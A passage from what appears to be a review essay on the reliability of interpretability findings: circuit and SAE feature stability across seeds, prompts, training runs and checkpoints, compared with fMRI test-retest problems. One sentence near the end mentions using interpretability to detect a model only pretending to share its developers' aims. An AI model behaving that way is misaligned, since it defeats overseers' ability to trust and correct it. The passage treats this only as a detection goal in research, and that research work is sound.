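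Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. Median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred both ways and pairs that transferred one way, and the lower figure of 0.45 comes from only seven pairs. Even 0.45 is far above chance, since each circuit contained the top 5% of connections and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.03. Testing a circuit on new versions of the task therefore provides information that comparing lists of connections does not.

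Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their pattern of connection scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about which examples share a mechanism, which makes sense because a clustering method can divide data into groups even where no real boundary exists.

### Different connections, similar steering vectors

A summary of a circuit can be more stable than the circuit's connections. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) built circuits from SAE features in several layers of Gemma-2 2B. It connected features that were active on the same prompts and had decoder directions that were at least slightly aligned. It then kept the 30 connections most specific to a behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user expresses), compared with a set of contrast prompts. Finally, it averaged the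 decoder directions of the features in those connections to get one steering vector per layer.

They repeated this with two random draws of the prompts. Toxicity and sycophancy were the behaviours they tried to reduce.

| Agreement between the two draws | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of connections | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Overlap of features | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.90 | 0.97 |

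The effect on behaviour was also similar for both draws. An average can stay much the same when some of its parts change. If two sets of 20 features share 15, and all the features are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity between the two averages is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. By the same reasoning, a feature overlap of 0.86 predicts a cosine of about 0.92, close to the 0.90 for toxicity. For sycophancy, the predicted cosine is only 0.77, but the actual one is 0.97, so the replaced features probably pointed in much the same direction as the new ones.

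Agreement was weaker when Saadatinia and colleagues compared random draws with their original set of prompts. The steering vectors had average cosines of 0.83 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy, while the connections overlapped by 0.43 and 0.22. The vectors were still more stable than the connections, but someone repeating the work with other prompts may not get cosines as high as 0.90 to 0.97.

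Changing only the contrast prompts had a larger effect. When ordinary web text replaced the contrast prompts for toxicity, only 7% of the connections overlapped. The vectors still had a cosine of 0.60 with the originals, and steering worked, though less well. For sycophancy, other contrast prompts lowered the cosine to between 0.33 and 0.45, and steering had little or no effect. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions, and contrast text in another format could not isolate the behaviour.

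To explain how a model produces toxic text, someone needs to know which connections are in the circuit, and a stable steering vector doesn't identify them. Those connections may not matter to someone who only wants to make the model less toxic, as long as the vector works.

### Random controls vary too

To show that a circuit matters, researchers often remove its components and compare the effect with that of removing random ones. Xu did this for the 11 induction heads that passed the lowest cut-off in Pythia 1B, using 11 random heads from the same layers as the control. Removing the random heads seemed to make the model about nine times as accurate, raising the share of test sequences it got right from 4.05% to 36.05%.

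Xu repeated the control with eight other random choices of heads. Accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu ran further experiments but could not explain why some choices improved the model so much. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the original random choice had been fairly typical.

Removing the 11 induction heads reduced accuracy to 0%, lower than removing any of the nine random sets did, so there is still evidence that these heads matter. But the size of the contrast depended heavily on which random heads were chosen. Xu recommends at least five random choices when a control has a large or unexpected effect. That rule might not have prevented the opposite error, where a researcher whose only control gave 0.65% accuracy could conclude that almost any 11 heads in those layers were equally important.

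## Do features and circuits recur across model runs and checkpoints?

Training an SAE from a new seed or searching for a circuit with resampled sentences doesn't change the language model. But developers retrain and update their models, and if an explanation applied to only one set of weights, researchers would have to work it out again each time. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they usually don't know whether it exists in a copy trained from another seed, or in the same model earlier in training.

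Whether features and circuits recur depends on what counts as the same. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes four ways two models can be alike: they can give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job.

Parts are the hardest to compare, because two separately trained models have no common coordinates. Neuron 12 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 12 in the other, and the direction that encodes "plural" in one may encode nothing in the other. Researchers use cosine similarity to match two SAEs on the same model, but this doesn't work across models unless they first align the two spaces. They can instead give both models the same text and compare how their parts respond. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention heads by the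 attention scores they assign between each pair of tokens, since these scores mean the same thing in every model.

### Fifty model runs

Training a language model many times is expensive, so nearly all the evidence comes from small models. The main resource is *PolyPythias* (2025), for which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds for each size. With the original models, this gives ten runs per size, each with 154 checkpoints. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training software shuffles documents and packs them into sequences.

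A collection like this lets researchers check whether a circuit appears in every model run, and whether it appears at the same point in training and in the same place in the model. Nine or ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty. A pattern that occurs in only 72% of all possible runs would appear in all nine runs of a sample about 5% of the time.

Average accuracy was very consistent across the 50 model runs. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers, both at the 410M size, where the loss suddenly spiked and accuracy dropped. Statistics computed from the weights became abnormal in these two runs long before their accuracy fell. A researcher who had trained only one 410M model would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

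Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For most of training, κ between two seeds was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means the two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. κ was higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models were only starting to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect this is because all the models began with the same wrong answers.

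Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations. At each stage of training, the probes worked about equally well across seeds. Because each model had its own probe, this shows that the models contained similar information but doesn't show whether they stored it in corresponding directions. They left the study of how circuits form to future work.

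### An early mistake that recurs

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used the collection to check an odd finding about indirect object identification (IOI), the task in which "Mary" is the correct answer and "John" is the name that appears twice. Early in training, Pythia models prefer "John". At step 2,000, the official 160M model gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one on only 32% of prompts, when guessing would give 50%. Its general ability to predict text kept improving all the while. (The dip is a bias between two unlikely answers, since the model's top prediction was neither name on about 99% of prompts.)

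Dahiya and Blondin looked for the same dip in nine other training runs of the 160M model. Three used a different overall seed, three a different order of training data, and three different starting weights. They also tested whether the repeated name matters by replacing the second "John" with a third name. The last column of the table shows how much this changed the correct name's average lead in score over the other name.

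| What changed | Lowest accuracy in the three runs | Effect of removing the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Overall seed | 15%, 25%, 31% | +0.58 to +1.18 |
| Data order | 19%, 31%, 36% | +1.03 to +1.35 |
| Starting weights | 27%, 29%, 36% | +0.86 to +1.51 |

The dip appeared in all nine runs, though its depth varied a lot. Removing the repetition led to an improvement in every run. In four runs, the model still scored the wrong name slightly higher after the edit, so repetition may not explain the whole bias in those runs.

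In the official 160M, 410M and 1B models, Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads that develop at different times. Early in training, some heads already copy the repeated name to the end of the sentence, while the head that later does most to suppress that name is almost inactive. In the 160M model, the share of this head's attention going from the end of the sentence to the second "John" rises from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000.

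They did not test these heads in the nine variants, so we know that the mistake recurs but not whether the same kind of circuit causes it each time. They did test the copying heads in one other, separately trained 160M model. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the score difference by 0.18. That is less than a quarter of the 0.80 improvement in the official model, although the two tests didn't use exactly the same prompts.

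Two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds allow a more direct comparison. In both, information about the repetition was already harmful at step 1,500, when the head that would later do the suppressing had practically no effect. By the end of training, that information was helpful and the suppressing head mattered. Events occurred in the same order in both models, but the suppressing head was different in each.

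### Similar timing, different heads

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found a similar combination in Pythia 14M, which has only 24 attention heads. They studied how the model distinguishes the meanings of a word like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each head, they measured how much attention goes from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They also measured how well distances between the model's representations of the ambiguous word predicted people's ratings of how related its two meanings are.

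They repeated both measurements on nine new seeds. In every seed, the attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with people's ratings also changed sharply at similar checkpoints across seeds. But the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

Rivière and Trott say the seeds were all trained on the same sequence of tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, say the sequence differed between seeds, as did the starting weights. The change of layer could therefore come from the data order as well as the starting weights.

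The recurring behaviour may also be simpler than telling word meanings apart. In the original 14M model, Rivière and Trott disabled two heads in layer 3 and the match with people's ratings got worse, so the heads do contribute. But when the text read "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two put most of its attention on "of", the word just before "lamb". In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerge at roughly the same checkpoints in every Pythia 14M seed. The recurring behaviour could therefore be general attention to the previous token, which helps when the informative word happens to come immediately before the ambiguous one.

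The training settings may largely determine this kind of timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes *B* (the number of text sequences per update) and context sizes *C* (the number of tokens per sequence). They recorded when induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, began to form. A simple formula predicts the number of updates this takes:

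updates = e^13.26 ÷ (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Other researchers see induction heads in Pythia somewhat later, at about 2 billion tokens, perhaps because the formula predicts when the heads start to form. Model size made no significant difference. Aoyama and colleagues also trained six of the configurations from three seeds each, and the emergence points hardly varied across seeds.

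The location of the heads seems to depend much more on chance. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a tiny two-layer model with 16 attention heads. They slightly varied each head's weights and measured how the effect on the model's overall loss varied with the effect on its prediction of a particular next token. If the changes to a head that hurt the model overall also tend to make a certain token less likely, the head is probably helping to predict that token. This gives each token in context 16 numbers, one per head. The researchers then plotted the tokens using UMAP, which places tokens with similar numbers close together.

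The four plots had very similar shapes and developed similarly, although the models used different heads for tasks such as induction. The general shape is weak evidence by itself because a single axis, on which the heads broadly support or oppose a token, accounts for over 95% of the variance and already dominated before the induction circuit formed. The result for the second axis is more specific. The induction circuit's heads had the largest weights on that axis in all four seeds, whichever heads those were. Still, four seeds is very few, since a pattern that occurs in 47% of training runs would appear in all four about 5% of the time.

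### Few individual neurons recur

Researchers can track a neuron, a single entry in a model's MLP layers, without training an SAE. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

With almost 100,000 candidates, some correlations will be fairly high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures contain much the same information, so they show what correlation to expect if individual neurons have no special role. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

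Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.2%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and more neurons would qualify under a lower one. But the models compared in each case had the same architecture and training data, so models that differ more would probably have even fewer matches.

The neurons that did recur were unusual in that they were inactive most of the time but occasionally strongly active, and they usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to words starting with a particular letter, and others to medical text. One lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.

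*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which recur across models, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so they are not just a by-product of training.

Two models can represent the same information even if few of their neurons match, because each may spread that information over its neurons differently. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found this in vision networks, which learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same individual directions. Other studies of vision networks disagreed about whether the representations were similar at all.

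### Equally accurate models can use different algorithms

Very small networks trained on arithmetic provide the clearest evidence that even the method of computation can differ. Gurnee and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhong and colleagues as showing that several algorithms can solve modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 = 3.

A network can do this by treating each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock face, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Adding the angles gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, or 3 o'clock.

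Another way is to find the angle of the point halfway between the two numbers, which is 225°, and double it. This also gives 450° and the answer 3. For numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 2 and 8, the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction, so the network needs another way to handle them. Networks that use the two methods could be equally accurate overall, and both would represent the numbers as a circle, so someone who looked only at accuracy or only at the representation might think they worked in the same way.

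Chughtai and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, which extend modular addition to operations such as combining rotations or reorderings, and they describe their evidence for universality as "mixed". It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. The networks had a single exact task, while a language model has to share its parts among a huge number of tasks, which might leave it with fewer workable methods or with more.

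### Heads change jobs while the algorithm persists

The same questions arise within a single model run, where each checkpoint continues training from the previous one. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits at 154 checkpoints as Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At each checkpoint, they took the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

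Models of different sizes learned the tasks after similar amounts of text. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of an IOI sentence, followed between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual attention heads didn't always keep the same function. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Wednesday, Thursday" lost this behaviour just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance hardly changed. Rivière and Trott saw something similar in Pythia 14M, where disabling one head did more harm early in training and disabling another did more harm later.

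To check whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how Pythia 160M solves IOI at the end of training. One group of heads detects the repeated name, and a second group uses this to steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name movers then copy the other name, while additional heads lower the score of the repeated one.

For each step, they compared the effect of disabling the identified heads with that of disabling everything that could contribute to the step. If disabling everything lowered the model's preference for the right name by 2.0, and disabling the identified heads lowered it by 1.4, those heads would account for 70% of the step. They identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, based on the heads' behaviour.

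The percentages stayed fairly steady after the circuit had formed, even when heads changed function. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The same steps were important in the larger models, which are separate model runs. Pythia 160M was the only model without heads specialised in detecting duplicate tokens.

This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but when the identified heads account for only half of a step, the other half could change without anyone noticing. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm only on IOI and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

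Tigges and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets of attention heads and MLPs in circuits from different checkpoints. Larger models had more stable circuits, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably even late in training. Some of this change may be due to fluctuations in circuit size, since circuits of different sizes can't overlap completely. Some may also be measurement error, since resampling the sentences can change the circuit found at a single checkpoint, and they had only 70 examples for two of the tasks.

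A researcher can't infer how an earlier checkpoint works from the final circuit alone. Tigges and colleagues applied their test only after every type of head had appeared. The dip that Dahiya and Blondin describe comes earlier, when the heads are starting to appear and the copying heads already work but the suppressing head does not.

### Following a feature as the model changes

SAE features raise a further problem because the SAE can change as well as the model. Researchers have three main ways to follow features from one checkpoint to another, or from a model to its fine-tuned version (one trained further for a purpose such as answering questions).

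The simplest way to test whether features survive between checkpoints is to apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the earlier checkpoint to activations from the later one. If the SAE still reconstructs the activations well and its features are active on the same kinds of text, the features have probably survived. If either check fails, some features may have disappeared or moved to directions that the SAE doesn't capture.

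Another option is to continue training the old SAE on the new activations. Each feature keeps its index, so features don't need to be matched afterwards. But a feature may stay similar only because training started from it, as with SAEs that share a seed. Features can also drift just because the SAE has trained for longer. Giving a copy of the SAE the same extra training on the old activations would show how much drift to expect when the model hasn't changed.

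The third option is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text and turns them into a single list of features. Each feature has one decoder direction per model. If both directions have substantial length, the models share the feature, but if one has shrunk to nearly zero, the feature seems to belong only to the other model.

The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look as if it belongs to one model. Suppose a feature is active at a strength of 1, and the best reconstruction needs a decoder length of 1.0 in the original model and 0.3 in the fine-tuned one. With a penalty of 0.8 times the length, training minimises

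(needed length − actual length)² + 0.8 × actual length

The solution makes each length 0.4 shorter than needed, or zero if that would be negative. The original model's direction shrinks to 0.6 and the fine-tuned model's to 0. Fine-tuning therefore appears to have deleted the feature when it only weakened it. A researcher can check for this error by testing whether the original feature still helps reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations.

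Probes and steering vectors are easier to follow because each is a single direction. Van der Wal and colleagues trained new probes at successive checkpoints and measured the angle between them. The angle grew until step 1,000, stayed high until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20° (a cosine of 0.94) by the end of training.

That doesn't show how long a probe remains usable. If each step moved the probe in an unrelated direction, the cosines would roughly multiply, and the cosine similarity would fall to about 0.54 after ten checkpoints. If most of the 20° came from noise in fitting the probe, the similarity would still be about 0.94. Running the old probe on a much later checkpoint would distinguish these two cases.

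An experiment by Dahiya and Blondin suggests that some directions persist through much of training. They copied the weights of the mature suppressing head into the same position in the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final score differences in the 160M model, 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. The transplanted head reads the early model's activations and adds its output to them, so it could hardly have helped unless some of the directions it uses already had a similar meaning after less than 2% of training.

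Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so a probe or steering vector is much more likely to still work after fine-tuning than to work on a model trained from another seed. Evidence from pre-training can't show how often it does. Some fine-tuning is meant to change the behaviour that a probe detects, and the probe could then still work on most text but fail on examples of that behaviour. A fair test would use those examples to compare the old direction with a new one fitted to the fine-tuned model.

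### From behaviour down to single features

The findings follow a rough pattern, in which broad descriptions of a model recur more often than detailed ones.

| Level | Across model runs | Across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average accuracy is similar in most runs, but individual answers agree only moderately | Mostly steady after the model learns a task, though IOI has an early dip |
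| Algorithm | The main IOI steps recur in Pythia models of several sizes, but small arithmetic networks can differ | The IOI steps persist after the circuit has formed |
| Information and subspace | Probes find similar information in each seed, and some vision networks share subspaces | Probes change less from one checkpoint to the next as training goes on |
| Component | Similar heads appear at similar times, often in different places | Heads can lose a job and others take it over |
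| Single neuron | About 1% to 4% of neurons have close counterparts | Most neurons shared between models remain shared |

Part of this pattern comes from how the levels are defined, since two models are more likely to fit the same broad description than the same narrow one. Any model that solves IOI must make "Mary" more likely than "John", and if it does so with attention heads, one of them will probably look like a name mover. Finding name movers in every model is therefore less surprising than finding the same specialised neuron. But the arithmetic networks show that a shared algorithm isn't guaranteed, so the algorithm's persistence in Pythia is still informative.

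The table omits SAE features because comparing them between models would also measure the instability of the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model shared only 42% of their features. If SAEs on two different models shared 30% by an equivalent matching rule, most of the disagreement might come from the SAEs. To measure the effect of changing the model, researchers would need to train several SAEs on each model and compare the overlap between models with the overlap within each one.

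Nearly all the cross-seed evidence comes from models with at most 410 million parameters, and the circuit comparisons across checkpoints include models only up to 2.8 billion. Dahiya and Blondin found signs of the same early reversal in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, but they used one official run per size and did not identify the heads.

It is hard to predict how the results would change in much larger models. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits were more stable across checkpoints in larger models. But Rivière and Trott found that disabling their chosen heads did about 30 times less harm in Pythia 410M than in Pythia 14M, probably because the larger model has many heads with overlapping functions, and which of them does a given job could depend even more on the seed.

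## How far does the fMRI comparison hold, and what does it mean for safety claims?

Scanning the same people twice is only loosely like training a second SAE on the same model. The table lists what researchers in each field repeat, the likely reasons their results differ, and the usual remedies.

| What researchers repeat | What changes | Why the results may differ | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
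| A task scan of the same people | Scanner noise, head movement, mood, tiredness | Random error, or real change in the people | More trials, more sessions, cleaner measures |
| A brain-trait study in new people | Who is in the sample | Sampling error, which selective publication makes worse | More people, publishing every result |
| An SAE run on the same model | The seed | Training got stuck, or several dictionaries are equally good | Longer training (up to a point), pooling several SAEs |
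| A circuit search in the same model | The example sentences | Sampling error, or a mixture of mechanisms | More examples, a separate circuit for each template |
| An analysis of the same data, in either field | The settings | Some settings are biased, or they answer different questions | Fixing the settings in advance, reporting several |
| A model run | Starting weights and data order | The networks really differ, or the method is unstable | Repeating the method within each model |

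The fMRI comparison is closest between brain-wide association studies and circuit searches. In both, researchers average over a sample and select the results that pass a cut-off. A different sample gives a different selection, and a larger sample makes the selection more stable. Training an SAE from a new seed has no close counterpart in a retest study, because the model and the text are identical each time.

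### Habits that both fields share

Researchers in both fields often rely on a single attempt, which hides how much the result depends on chance or on the analyst. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper led by the same researcher as the circuit-resampling study, cites an fMRI project in which research groups got different results when they used the same data to answer the same question.

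Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with comparisons of SAE designs. If the difference between two designs is smaller than the difference between two seeds of the same design, it may be luck, but few published comparisons have checked for this rigorously. Training extra seeds takes a lot of compute. Even Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used one seed for most of their comparisons and three seeds at only one sparsity level.

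Choosing the most striking results makes the problem worse. Some brain researchers picked the voxels that correlated best with a trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels, which was bound to look large. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar error with SAEs. A researcher who trains classifiers on many SAEs and reports the one with the best test score may wrongly conclude that SAEs beat other methods. A blog post about that project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, reports that promising SAE results kept disappearing once the team found a strong simple method for comparison.

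Unstable findings can also be given convincing interpretations. A brain researcher may see activity in the amygdala and infer that the person was afraid, although the amygdala responds to other things too. An interpretability researcher may read the passages that activate a feature and infer that the model uses it to represent legal language. Barez and colleagues suggest testing such an interpretation by checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating the feature alone produces the concept, and whether the effect is limited to that concept.

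### Researchers can measure a network exactly

An fMRI scan is a noisy measurement of a person who changes from day to day, whereas a researcher can recompute a trained network's activations almost exactly. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers can also calculate a component's causal effect exactly for one input and one corrupted version of that input. The variation Méloux's team found between inputs is therefore a property of the network rather than measurement error.

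Models are also easier to intervene on than brains. A researcher can disable an attention head, run the model on 10,000 sentences, and then restore it with no lasting effect. She can also build a control network with the same architecture and random weights. Brain researchers can interfere with a healthy brain only in limited ways, and they have no equivalent of the random network.

This exactness applies to the network but not to the SAE used to describe it. Training a new SAE is more like redrawing the map of brain regions before the second scan than like scanning the same person again.

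The average ICC of 0.397 for task fMRI isn't comparable with the 30% of features that two SAEs shared on Llama 3 8B. The ICC measures how consistently the same brain region's response ranks people across two scans. The 30% is only the overlap between the features the two SAEs found, so it doesn't show how consistently a shared feature ranks anything.

A researcher could get a figure more like the ICC by using 1,000 passages of text in place of people. She would score each passage with a feature and again with that feature's counterpart in another SAE, then calculate the ICC from the two sets of scores. The result might well be high, since Lim and colleagues found that matched features in a smaller model were active on much the same tokens. But 70% of the Llama features would have no counterpart to test. To get an fMRI figure comparable to the 30% that do, a researcher would let an algorithm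 divide each scan into regions from scratch and calculate the share of regions that appeared both times.

### More data can't break a tie

Averaging repeated fMRI scans works because random errors tend to cancel, but averaging features across training runs fails when the runs produce different, equally good answers. If one SAE has a feature pointing at 0° in some plane and another has one at 60°, their average points at 30°, a direction that neither SAE uses.

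Psychologists have the same problem in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. A model with one verbal ability and one mathematical ability might fit a set of scores. A model with a general ability and a second factor for being better with words than with numbers would fit them equally well, and testing more people would not help psychologists choose between the two.

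*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of different circuits passing the same test equally well. A tiny network takes an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets everything outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied, because they are interchangeable.

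The tie disappears if the researcher also sets one component to 1 when the input is 0. A circuit's prediction stays the same when the researcher changes components outside it.

| Input | Intervention | Full network's output | Prediction from A alone | Prediction from B alone | Prediction from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
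| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components gets every row right. The two new interventions reveal this, which more examples of the first two rows would not have done. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

It can also be hard to tell whether a disagreement comes from noise or from a tie between equally good dictionaries. Noise should fade as the data increase, so a disagreement that levels off, as the share of unstable features in GPT-2 did, may indicate a tie. But it would also level off if training kept getting stuck on worse solutions. Comparing the losses can help, because two dictionaries are not tied if one has a clearly lower loss.

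### The dead salmon and the random network

In the original 2009 dead-salmon scan, researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the threshold, about 50 will pass.

The salmon error is different from poor test-retest reliability. A second scan of the salmon would probably have picked out a different 50 voxels, so either a repeat or a stricter threshold could have exposed the mistake. A stricter threshold does not improve the ICC of a person's amygdala response, which can be low even when researchers plan a single measurement in advance.

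*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, sample or settings, or researchers skip a needed correction | A circuit that changes with the example sentences |
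| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A circuit of 10 connections for a behaviour that needs 1,000 |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A alone and B alone in the tiny network |
| Mismatch with the claim | Researchers measure something other than what they claim | A probe detects a concept, and researchers conclude that the model computes with it |

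Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with random networks can catch many mismatched claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem and divides it into two kinds.

Underspecification means the observations leave too many explanations open. It mainly affects methods that predict or reconstruct, such as probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to restrict the permitted explanations, for example by penalising complexity. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects causal methods such as circuit discovery, and the remedy is to try more kinds of intervention. Using the wrong remedy can do harm. In the tiny network, restricting the search to the smallest circuits would rule out the only circuit that passes every test.

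To catch false discoveries, the paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper compares BERT, an older language model, with 100 copies that have random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and much of that information survives a random network. A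 probe can therefore succeed even if the trained layers add little.

In a third test, probes on Pythia 160M predicted the locations of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in location on their own, and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, with a clear difference by the final layers. Training therefore seems to add spatial information, but comparing the trained model only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

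A false finding from a random network can recur when the analysis is repeated, because the network's weights stay fixed, unlike the noise behind the salmon's active voxels. The paper therefore recommends both controls and measures of uncertainty, such as how much results vary across seeds, datasets and checkpoints. It also recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well. These standards don't apply to exploratory work, which aims to generate ideas.

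### A stable result can still be wrong

An algorithm that breaks the tie between A and B alphabetically will find A every time, with a Jaccard overlap of 1.00 between attempts, but it will miss half of the mechanism. Disabling A would then not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it.

Two SAEs can also match for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs on Gemma-2 2B with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. Two such SAEs with the same seed would have identical directions even if they were trained on different text. Comparing SAEs with different seeds would reveal the problem, because their directions would differ.

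Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with restricted training. In one version they fixed the encoder, and in another they let each decoder direction move no more than about 37° from its starting point. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on standard tests.

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
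| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Each of these SAEs still learns some of its parts, and a limit of 37° allows a good deal of learning. But the results show that an SAE can score well on these tests without finding the model's own features. A seed comparison and a quality test detect different faults, so an SAE that passes one still needs the other.

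Careful analysis by hand can also give a convincing but incomplete answer. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks had learned a particular algorithm. In 2024, a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covered them.

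### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose see SAE features as useful categories, but not as the only correct ones. These categories are much like a city's postal districts and school catchment areas, which can have quite different boundaries and still each serve their purpose. Paulo and Belrose add that researchers can divide each category into smaller ones.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a related argument in 2025. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and are unsure whether such concepts exist. But they think a decent approximation could be enough to investigate a strange failure or detect that a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

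This is a good reply to the demand for a single correct dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also judges explanations by their usefulness, but points out that tests of usefulness need controls. If SAEs with random parts do as well on a task as fully trained SAEs, success on that task is poor evidence that the learned features were responsible.

How stable an explanation needs to be depends on its use. A feature that appears in only one SAE can still give a researcher a good idea to test in other ways. Evidence that a model is safe usually needs to be more stable.

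| Safety use | What has to stay the same | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of a model's features | The features, across seeds and dictionary sizes | Their order |
| An audit that vouches for a later checkpoint | The mechanism that the audit relied on | Which heads carry it out, if the audit allows for this |
| A fixed probe | Its accuracy on the deployed model's inputs | How an SAE divides up the rest of the model |
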